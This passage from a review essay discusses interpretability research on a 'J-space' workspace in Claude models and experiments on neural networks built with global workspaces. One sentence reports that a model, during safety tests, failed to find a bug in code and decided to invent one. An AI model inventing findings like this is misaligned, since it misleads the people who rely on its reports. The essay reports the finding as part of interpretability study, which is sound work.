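| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Hugo |
| Give that language's word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Notice a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |
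| State how many characters a line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the passage with line breaks in the right place | breaks near the right column | no change |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The model uses the language of a passage when continuing it and the line length when placing line breaks, but neither use goes through the J-space.

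The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in every task, including those where swapping it made no difference. So the J-space can contain information that a given task doesn't use. In the other experiment, the line count was absent while the model was just continuing the text, and appeared when a question called for it. Dehaene and Naccache see this as a neat demonstration of information moving from an automatic to an accessible form on demand.

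The question about the first letter comes closest in the study to requiring a new combination of operations. The model can count characters and spell numbers, but its training probably included few texts that combined these skills to find the first letter of the word for a line's length. Number words appeared in the lens at more positions for this question than for the direct one, though the answer contains no number. The theory predicts this when two familiar skills have to work together for the first time. However, the novelty is small, and the question specified which skills to combine.

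### Removing the J-space

The swaps each changed one concept, but in a broader test on Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-space's main contents. At each token, across a band of layers, they found the ten most active word vectors and deleted the model's activity along them. They kept any word that was among the model's ten most likely next words, because deleting it would have stopped the model from giving its answer. All the layers still ran, so the model did as much computation as before.

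Ordinary text prediction mostly survived. On the questions with a hidden step, accuracy fell to nearly zero under the heaviest of three versions of the ablation. The researchers then ran fourteen tasks:

- Performance stayed at or near normal on multiple-choice exam questions, picking the odd one out, copying an answer from a given passage, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical.
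- It dropped well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 on decoding a simple letter-shifting cipher, completing analogies, summarising, general-knowledge questions, questions with a hidden step, translation and writing sonnets.
- On the GSM8K word problems, the ablated model did much better when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once.

Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space is needed for assembling an abstract idea of the context and generating something from it, but not for shallow classification and comparison. However, their results also differ by the form of the answer. Every task that survived let the model choose from a few options or copy words already on the page, while every task that collapsed required it to produce words of its own. Performance suffered even on general-knowledge questions, which take mainly recall, a process workspace theory would count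 as routine. Sparing the ten most likely next words protects the next word, but not necessarily words the model is preparing for later in the sentence.

This can't be the whole explanation, since the ablated model could still write fluent text, and the Spanish swap separated routine from flexible use without requiring longer answers. But it does make the fourteen tasks weaker evidence for the division of labour than the swaps are. A fairer comparison would use the same problem in both forms, for example by asking for the missing word of an analogy, first without options and then with four to choose from.

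The word-problem result may explain some of the failures in the games. Gurnee and colleagues interpret it as the model writing down what it would otherwise have to hold in its J-space. If so, a chain of thought can substitute for part of the internal workspace, and a harness that discards the chain of thought removes that substitute. This fits the large gains from returning the model's reasoning and notes to it.

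### How much it resembles the workspace in the brain

Dehaene and Naccache call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research. They accept most of the parallels that Anthropic draws, including limited capacity, flexible use of one content in many computations, and the division between deliberate and automatic work. They also accept a structural parallel, based on findings by Gurnee and colleagues. The processing step in the next layer amplifies J-space vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, and about 1% of the attention heads in the relevant layers specialise in relaying J-space contents from one token to another.

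Removing these heads made the model much worse at identifying concepts planted in its activity. The researchers planted a concept such as "lightning" while the model read a prompt, then asked whether it detected anything. The model normally named the concept 54% of the time, but only 9% of the time without the heads. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce its performance. This is more direct evidence of a broadcast than any available for the human brain, where nobody can delete only the relevant connections.

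Dehaene and Naccache stress that the J-space emerged from training, although neither the architecture nor the training was designed to produce it. Goyal and Bengio had expected that designers would need to build in such a bottleneck.

One criticism in the first draft of the commentary was that the study had not shown all-or-none ignition. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment that blended two country names in a single word of a sentence such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the model's activity followed the proportions of the blend. From about a third of the way through the network, it settled on one country or the other, with a sharp switch between them.

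This shows that the model commits to one interpretation. The decisive experiment that Dehaene and Naccache had proposed was to show a model an image at varying contrast and see whether its J-space switches on at a threshold. That would test whether a faint input enters the J-space, while blending two strong inputs tests which content enters. Activity outside the J-space also committed to one interpretation, though somewhat later, so the sharp switch is not unique to the workspace. Ignition in the brain sustains itself through feedback from later stages to earlier ones, which a transformer lacks while processing a single token.

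Dehaene and Naccache consider this lack of self-sustaining activity a key difference from the brain. A transformer may make up for it in two ways. Its layers work in sequence, so it can carry out several steps before it produces a word. On "(4 + 17) × 2 + 7", the lens showed Opus 4.5 reaching 21, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 in the last layers. A model can also write down a result and read it back. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps a model can take without writing anything down, whereas a person can think about an idea for as long as they like without putting it into words. Gurnee and colleagues also note that writing has far less bandwidth than the brain's internal loops.

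The figure of about 25 active vectors is much larger than the three or four items that Dehaene and Naccache give for human working memory, but it overstates the number of ideas, because several vectors may belong to one idea. After reading just "shark" in a list of animals, the model had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" in its J-space. When Gurnee and colleagues gave it lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were present at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. Holding two concepts at once was almost no harder for the model than holding one. But when it had to do arithmetic while holding a concept, the answer reached the J-space in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it did the arithmetic alone. So there is some competition, though possibly milder than in people.

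Lasting memory bears most directly on new problems. Dehaene and Naccache observe that a conversation does not change the model's long-term connections. So a model can't make a new combination routine during a game, whereas in their theory the brain can. What the model discovers on the first level has to stay in the record, and the model must retrieve it from there at each move. Attention makes this easier than it would be for a person, since it can reach any earlier token still in the context window.

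Both commentators have a stake in the result, because it supports a theory they have developed for decades, and they discussed the work with the Anthropic team while it was in progress. Dehaene also acknowledges using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to help with the first draft. The commentary is frank about the gaps, but it is less independent than a replication by another laboratory. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which contains invited replies by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes one such replication. Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on an open-weight model, so the J-space is probably not unique to Claude. Anthropic has also released its code and test prompts, so others can check the other findings.

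### Tests borrowed from experiments on people

Dehaene and Naccache suggested that Anthropic give Claude the tests that researchers use on people and patients. Results from two of these tests came in while the commentary was being revised.

One experiment is based on the exclusion task that the blindsight patient GY failed. The model read a sentence that implied a country without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 items that the intact model got right under both instructions. When they ablated the vector for the implied concept in the first part of the workspace layers, the model could still name the concept, but it failed to avoid it about five times as often. Ablating a different concept of the same category had a much smaller effect.

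This result is the closest to the evidence needed for the inference about novel problems, because a player who meets an unfamiliar game often has to hold back the obvious response. The model seems to use an early J-space representation of the tempting answer to reject it. The fact that naming survived fits the theory less well, since an explicit report should need the workspace too. But naming did suffer when the researchers ablated the later workspace layers, which suggests that different layers of the J-space have different functions.

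The other test adapts the conditioning experiments in which a gap separates the tone from the puff of air. In the version for Claude, the first word of a sequence determines the last, so a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river", with other words in between. Dehaene and Naccache report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impaired the model when the gap was longer, but not when the two words were adjacent. This is surprising, because attention can reach back over a few words, so nothing should need to hold the first word in the meantime. If the finding holds up, it would mean the model keeps track of new associations partly through its workspace. The commentary gives no figures, and no results for the local-global test, which it also recommends.

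They also asked for tests of self-monitoring, and Gurnee and colleagues have suggestive evidence. They told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The model could not comply, much like people told not to think of a white bear. In Sonnet 4.5, words beginning with "fail" appeared in the J-space on 93% of these trials and "damn" on 82%. Before the model was trained as an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. The researchers call this a tentative trace of metacognition, but admit that the words may be a reaction to the instruction rather than to the failure.

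Registering a problem is only useful if it changes what the model does next. In another experiment, the researchers made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option. When the forced opening was a factual error, the model nearly always corrected itself or stopped. An ARC player that has settled on a wrong theory could similarly represent an objection internally without changing its next move.

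### What the lens leaves out

Gurnee and colleagues list several limitations that matter more for new problems than for the ones they tested. The lens can name only single-token concepts, so it shows "blackmail" as "black". The researchers built two experimental extensions that handle longer expressions. One of them, applied to Haiku 4.5 as it processed faulty code, produced the phrase "delete keys while iterating". This correctly describes the bug, so some of the limits come from the lens.

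Other limits may be in the model. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show which belongs to which. In the bucket-and-paint game cd82, the player needs to relate "turn" and "paint" in the right order, not just have both active together. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that the model adds such structure to its workspace, but their method can't detect it.

The J-space also consists of things the model could say. People can hold a spatial layout or an intended movement in mind without a word for it, which helps when the rule of a puzzle is about shapes. The rule of an invented game has no name until the player gives it one. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the workspace is verbal because the model can act only by producing words, and they predict that models that generate images might develop a visual component. Still, describing an unfamiliar mechanism in several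 words may be enough, and GPT-6 Astra did roughly that when it invented a shorthand for the pieces of its games.

### From flexible tasks to new ones

None of the fourteen tasks resembled an ARC puzzle. The capital of China, the number of legs on an ant and the Spanish for "hello" all appear many times in the training data, and the questions make clear which facts to use. The study therefore shows a broadcast carrying known contents to known operations, whereas a player in an ARC game first has to find out which operations there are. A separate test is needed to find out whether a workspace can recombine its contents or only relay them.

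The study's vocabulary also makes it easy to overstate its findings. Gurnee and colleagues say that it isn't always obvious which tasks need the J-space, and that one could operationally define an automatic task in a language model as one that doesn't need it. Under that definition, the claim that automatic tasks don't need the J-space is true by definition, whatever the experiments find. Baars's definition of a conscious event has the same weakness. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict whether an arbitrary task will engage the J-space.

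The circularity is easy to avoid by defining routine tasks independently of the J-space, most obviously by how much the model has practiced them. Researchers could teach a model a new cipher and ablate the J-space at intervals during training. Workspace theory predicts that the damage will shrink as the cipher becomes familiar. If ablation did as much harm after a million examples as after ten, the J-space would be needed for some kinds of task regardless of how new they are.

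Opus 4.6 has a J-space that affects what it writes. When Gurnee and colleagues ablated it while the model described its own stream of consciousness, the model's language became flat and mechanical, whereas disturbances of the same size elsewhere had little effect. They also read the J-space during safety tests, and the lens showed "panic" when the model failed to find a bug in some code and decided to invent one. They did not run the country swaps or the fourteen tasks on Opus 4.6, so we can only infer from Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 that its J-space also serves many operations at once. The inference is fairly safe, because the models come from the same company and the same structure appears in all those tested.

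This defeats the simplest missing-broadcast explanation, that models failed at new games because they had no broadcast at all. Opus 4.6 very probably had one and still made almost no progress. It looks like an actual case of a solver that has a broadcast but lacks something else.

The result is compatible with a broadcast that is too closely tied to words, can't represent how its contents are related, or is too short-lived to carry an idea from one move to the next. There is some support for the last possibility, because the harness discarded Opus 4.6's private reasoning after every move. But that also means we can't tell from the score how much of the failure came from the broadcast and how much from the harness. The 0.50% score is equally compatible with an adequate broadcast in a model that had too little practice at exploring or used its moves on poor guesses.

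The lens could help separate these cases. Researchers could look at the J-space of an open-weight model playing cd82 when it should combine the bucket and the paint. If one of the two facts is missing, although the model can state it when asked, that fact has failed to reach the workspace. If both are there and the model still makes the wrong move, it has failed to relate them or to choose the right action. Planting the missing fact, as was done with "lightning", would then show whether the model lacked only access to it.

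Anyone who attributes the models' failures to a limited broadcast also has to specify the limit before looking at the scores. Otherwise, "too weak" can explain any failure, and a stronger broadcast can explain any later success. If the claim is that the workspace is too verbal, for instance, models should do worse on puzzles about shapes than on equally new puzzles about words, and ablating the J-space should lower their scores less on the shape puzzles than on the word puzzles.

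## Whether adding a workspace helps with unfamiliar problems

Researchers can build a workspace into a model instead of looking for one in a finished model. They train a network with a workspace and a similar network without one, then compare the two on problems unlike the training examples. If the broadcast explanation is right, the network with the workspace should do better, and its lead should grow as the problems become less familiar. The comparison is fair only if both networks start with the same skills and do about the same amount of computation.

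### A workspace for specialist modules

*Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace* (Goyal, Didolkar, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) was an early attempt to add a workspace to neural networks. It added one to the transformer and to RIMs, a recurrent network made of separate modules. The specialists are the input positions in the transformer and the modules in RIMs. In the ordinary versions, every specialist exchanges information with every other, so 100 specialists make 10,000 exchanges at each step. In the workspace version, the specialists write to a few shared slots and then read from them. With eight slots, that takes 800 writes and 800 reads.

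The specialists compete to write. The slots are updated by

M ← softmax(Q × Kᵀ / √d) × V

where M is the contents of the slots, Q is computed from their current contents, K and V are computed from the specialists' states, and d is the size of the vectors in K. The softmax turns the match between each slot and each specialist into a share, so a specialist that matches well contributes more. In a stricter version only the best few can write at all. Each specialist k then updates its own state h by adding what it reads:

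h_k ← h_k + Σ_j s_kj × v_j

Here v_j comes from slot j, and s_kj is the weight that specialist k gives to that slot. Every specialist can read every slot, so this is a broadcast. The limit on which specialists may write to the slots follows from the assumption in Bengio's consciousness prior that a few concepts at a time are enough.

Goyal and colleagues expected the design to help in new situations, such as when a driver hears an unfamiliar thud under the wheels. If modules have learned to communicate only in pairs, the signal may never reach the module that should react, whereas a shared channel carries it to all of them.

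Most of Goyal and colleagues' experiments did not test whether a workspace helps with unfamiliar problems, because the test cases were of the same kind as the training cases. The closest test used 36 pairs of Atari games, with each network trained on the first game for 10 million steps and then on the second for another 10 million. RIMs with a workspace modestly outperformed RIMs without one, with a median performance ratio of 1.13 on the first game and 1.11 on the second. Goyal and colleagues attribute this to better transfer to the second game and less forgetting of the first. But because the networks practised both games at length, the result concerns how well earlier learning supports later learning, rather than how well a network handles a game it has never played.

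Both networks had separate modules, so modularity alone cannot explain the gain, but a bottleneck might. In another experiment, networks predicted the paths of bouncing balls, and Goyal and colleagues scored how well each network told the balls apart, with 1 as a perfect score. A network without a workspace scored 0.28. Networks with a workspace scored 0.15 with two slots, 0.92 with five and 0.35 with ten. All three had the broadcast, so most of the difference in their scores came from the size of the bottleneck.

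On a task that required tracking a hidden object in a video, the best workspace version was right 71.3% of the time and an ordinary transformer 70.8%, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. A Set Transformer, which also passes information through a bottleneck but does not keep the bottleneck's contents from one layer to the next, was right 65.3% of the time. Goyal and colleagues also compared their workspace with a transformer that applies attention twice and with a workspace that loses its contents between steps. They conclude that letting many specialists exchange information jointly and keeping the workspace's contents between steps both matter.

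### Learning to add by counting

*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) tests unfamiliar cases more directly. It draws on Sackur and Dehaene's finding that people need conscious control to chain two operations. The paper's network adds by counting up, as children often do before they have memorized sums. One module reads a digit, another adds one, and a third outputs the answer. A router receives the number to be added and controls which module exchanges information with the workspace at each step.

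To add 3 to 2, the router opens the input module, which puts 2 in the workspace. It then opens the counting module three times, which changes the workspace to 3, then 4, then 5. Finally it opens the output module. The network gives only the last digit of a sum, so 9 + 8 comes out as 7.

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen compared a workspace network with a small transformer and an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, after tuning all three designs in the same way. They trained the networks to add some numbers and tested them on others. In one condition, for example, the networks practised adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to add 9. The workspace network had fewer weights but did significantly better in every condition except one, in which the networks practised adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then added 8. The other two did worse the further the test went beyond the training range. The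 size of the workspace network's lead appears only in a chart.

The workspace network took longer to become confident when it had more to add, while the other two settled on an answer almost at once, as if recalling it.

However, the workspace network had a large advantage, or more priors in Chollet's terms, because Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen wrote its counting module by hand for this test. The other networks had to learn from examples what adding one means. The workspace network also had no broadcast in the strict sense, because a module can use the contents of the workspace only to the extent that the router opens its gate. Ready-made modules, a place to keep the running total and a router that can count would be enough to explain the result. A fairer comparison would let the transformer call the same counting module.

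In a second version, the network read handwritten digits and learned the counting step itself, with 90.0% accuracy on new images. The researchers first had to show it the correct order for opening the modules, and they did not test this version on unseen numbers.

The experiment shows that a network with the right parts can learn to chain them into longer sequences than it has practised, as Dehaene and Naccache's account requires. But leaving out one number removes only ten sums, all of which use a familiar operation.

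VanRullen also worked with Benjamin Devillers on a workspace that connects separately trained vision and language networks. Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, report that with this workspace the system needed fewer matched pictures and descriptions. That fits Goyal and Bengio's claim that the right assumptions let a system learn from fewer examples. But much of the saving came from training the system to translate a representation into the other format and back, which lets it learn from unmatched data. This training requires a shared format, but representations don't have to compete for limited space.

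### Adding a workspace to a pretrained model

These networks are tiny compared with a frontier language model. A transformer also already has a shared channel, so it may be unclear what a workspace would add. *MANAR* (Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits, 2026) argues that ordinary attention lets everything communicate with everything, without the bottleneck that workspace theory describes. Its design replaces attention with a layer that passes information through a trainable memory of abstract concepts.

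The Global Key-Value Workspace, by Zafeirios Fountas and colleagues (2026), adds a workspace to already trained language models. As a model reads, it stores numbers for each token, called keys and values, which attention uses to process later tokens. According to Huang and Wang, the method selects components of this store, writes them to a workspace and broadcasts the result back to all components. They report that reasoning improved, and that selecting fewer components preserved much of the performance of a full broadcast with less computation.

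Huang and Wang do not report the size of the gain, the baseline, or whether any of the problems were unlike the training data. Their summary suggests that limiting capacity mainly saved computation, since a full broadcast seems to have worked at least as well. In the bouncing-ball experiment, by contrast, the limit itself helped. Huang and Wang's gain could still come from the extra processing of stored information, whether or not a workspace is the best way to organise that processing.

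An earlier system shows that a related method can help without a separate workspace. Oomerjee, Fountas and colleagues (2025), in *Bottlenecked Transformers*, added a small network that rewrites parts of the same store each time the model finishes a line of reasoning. It rewrites the latest line and the older entries that the line drew on most. They argue that a good internal state Z should minimise

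I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

where X is the reasoning so far, Y is the next step, I measures how much one thing reveals about another, and β sets how much prediction matters relative to compression. Once a model has worked out that a shopkeeper has 12 apples left, the next step needs the 12 but probably not the shopkeeper's name. On their analysis, ordinary training encourages a model to keep both.

The rewriting raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6.6 percentage points. The comparisons included models given extra blank tokens, which provide more time to compute, so extra steps alone probably don't explain the gain. Better selection of what to remember may therefore account for some of a workspace's benefit. The benchmarks tested mathematical reasoning, not unfamiliar kinds of problem.

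Huang and Wang also describe work by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) on attention heads that carry useful information only in combination. Disabling these heads harmed mathematical reasoning disproportionately, and training only these heads with reinforcement learning produced larger gains than training random heads. This suggests that developers can strengthen the integration a model already has, which would be simpler than adding a new component.

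### Passing on an answer or working it out

Even a fair comparison with a clear gain would not show what the network does with its workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, by Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu, illustrates this problem with a small example. A network has to answer "Where is the football?" One module, the source, can read who holds each object. A second, the receiver, can read where each person is. The network answers correctly but fails when the researchers cut the channel between the modules.

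Two explanations fit these facts. In the first, which He and Wu call recombination, the source sends the name of the person who holds the football, and the receiver looks up where that person is. In the second, which they call relay, the source already has the location and sends it to the receiver, which only repeats it. Workspace theory needs recombination to explain how people solve novel problems, because a relay works only if some module already has the answer.

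To tell the two apart, He and Wu use a pair of inputs. In the first, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. They run the network on the first input but replace the source's message with the one it produced for the second. The answer is still "room" if the receiver ignores the message, and "kitchen" if it passes on the answer for the second input. If the receiver combines the message with its own records, the answer is "hospital", because the message identifies Bill and the receiver's records put him there.

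Nobody holding the football is in the hospital in either input, so neither input would lead the source to send that answer. Researchers often swap messages in this way, but usually with inputs for which relay and recombination give the same result. He and Wu checked their version on small networks built either to relay or to recombine, and it was right in all 4,096 cases.

They then applied it to trained models. They trained four copies of the main one, which has 6.9 million weights and four modules that can communicate only through a workspace with competition and broadcast.

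| Model | Correct on new questions | Correct with the workspace off | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 98% of those needing both facts | 21–27% | recombined in 97.2% of cases |
| Source can read everything, receiver's records scrambled in training | at least 511 of 512 | fails | relayed in 511 of 512 |
| Same design, records left intact | at least 511 of 512 | fails | recombined in 512 of 512 |
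| One module reads all the records | all | 2,017 of 2,048 | unchanged in 2,048 of 2,048 |

The two models in the middle rows differ only in their training data. In the first, the receiver's records changed at random during training, so the source had to work out the answer. The two models had the same accuracy and responded the same way to switching off the workspace and to the usual kind of swap. He and Wu trained four more models with the records scrambled in only a quarter of the examples, and these models relayed in 428 to 512 of 512 cases.

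The last row shows that a network can have a working broadcast and barely use it. In that network, one module could read all the records and learned to do both steps itself. A higher score from such a network would not be evidence for or against the value of its workspace.

These results link the broadcast explanation to the training-data explanation. If a developer builds a workspace into a model but trains it on examples that one module can always answer alone, the model could learn mostly to pass answers along. It might then fail when no single module has the answer. But the training data does not have to be perfect. Eight other models all recombined in 97% of cases, even though one module could have answered alone.

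He and Wu also found that the message works by changing which record the receiver looks up, from Jeff's to Bill's. When they left the swapped message in place but restored the receiver's original lookup, the original answer came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. In another version, one source served three receivers, which held records of locations, colours and access rights. A single swapped message made all three give their own recombined answers in 84% of cases, compared with 3% before the swap. This is good evidence of a broadcast that several processes use in different ways.

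One experiment tested the main models, without further training, on worlds with eight objects, people and places instead of the four used in training. The swap raised the share of recombined answers from 0.4% to 95%. But the questions still required the same two steps, and He and Wu tested how the models used the workspace, not whether it gave them an advantage over a network without one.

Their method also shows that removing a workspace can understate how much a model uses it. They trained two models with a second route between the modules. With the workspace switched off, these models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512, but swapping a message changed 76 and 134 of their answers to the recombined one. The ablations of the J-space in Claude need the same caution, because Claude may normally use the J-space for a task it can also do without it.

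Neither Goyal and colleagues nor Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen ran such a swap. It is hardly necessary for the addition network, because the input module receives only one of the two numbers and so cannot compute the sum. The gains in the Atari games are harder to interpret, since any module might have learned to do more than its designers intended.

### Shared notes as a workspace

A workspace can also be outside the network. A language agent is a program that calls a language model repeatedly and stores observations, plans and memories as text for later calls to read. In *A case for AI consciousness*, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2024) argue that if global workspace theory is correct, such agents either are already conscious or could become so with modest changes. Their conclusion is about felt experience, but the argument about novel problems depends only on their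 functional claim that an agent's shared text can do the job of a workspace.

*Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) breaks that job into six markers: global availability, several processes running at once, coordinated selection, limited capacity, contents that persist and change in a controlled way, and selection that depends on goals. An agent's notes are plainly globally available, because every later call can read them, and they can persist and change in a controlled way, because they last from one call to the next. Limited capacity is doubtful when a model can read many pages at once. An agent that is one model called repeatedly also has no separate specialists to receive a broadcast.

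An agent made of several specialised models would come closer. Shang (2026), in *"Theater of Mind" for LLMs*, proposes an architecture based on workspace theory, arguing that a language model does nothing until prompted and has no continuity of its own over time. But an agent could have all six markers and still relay answers. He and Wu's results apply here too, since they intend their test for any system whose parts pass messages, including groups of agents.

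The best evidence that shared notes help with novel problems comes from the ARC-AGI-3 games, where Gemini 3.8 Flash did better when the harness prompted it to take notes. The same model wrote and read the notes, so the gain is evidence that memory helps, and it would have appeared whether or not the model has a broadcast.

A better experiment would give several specialised agents an unfamiliar game and a fixed number of calls to the model. The agents would all read a common set of notes in one condition and only their own notes in the other. If sharing matters, the agents with common notes should do better, and swapping a note could then show why. Suppose one agent works out what the keys do and another works out the goal. The researchers replace the first agent's note with one from a game in which a different key turns the bucket. If the second agent recombines the new note with what it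 already knows, it will press that key to reach the goal it worked out. If it only relays what it reads, it will carry out the plan from the other game.
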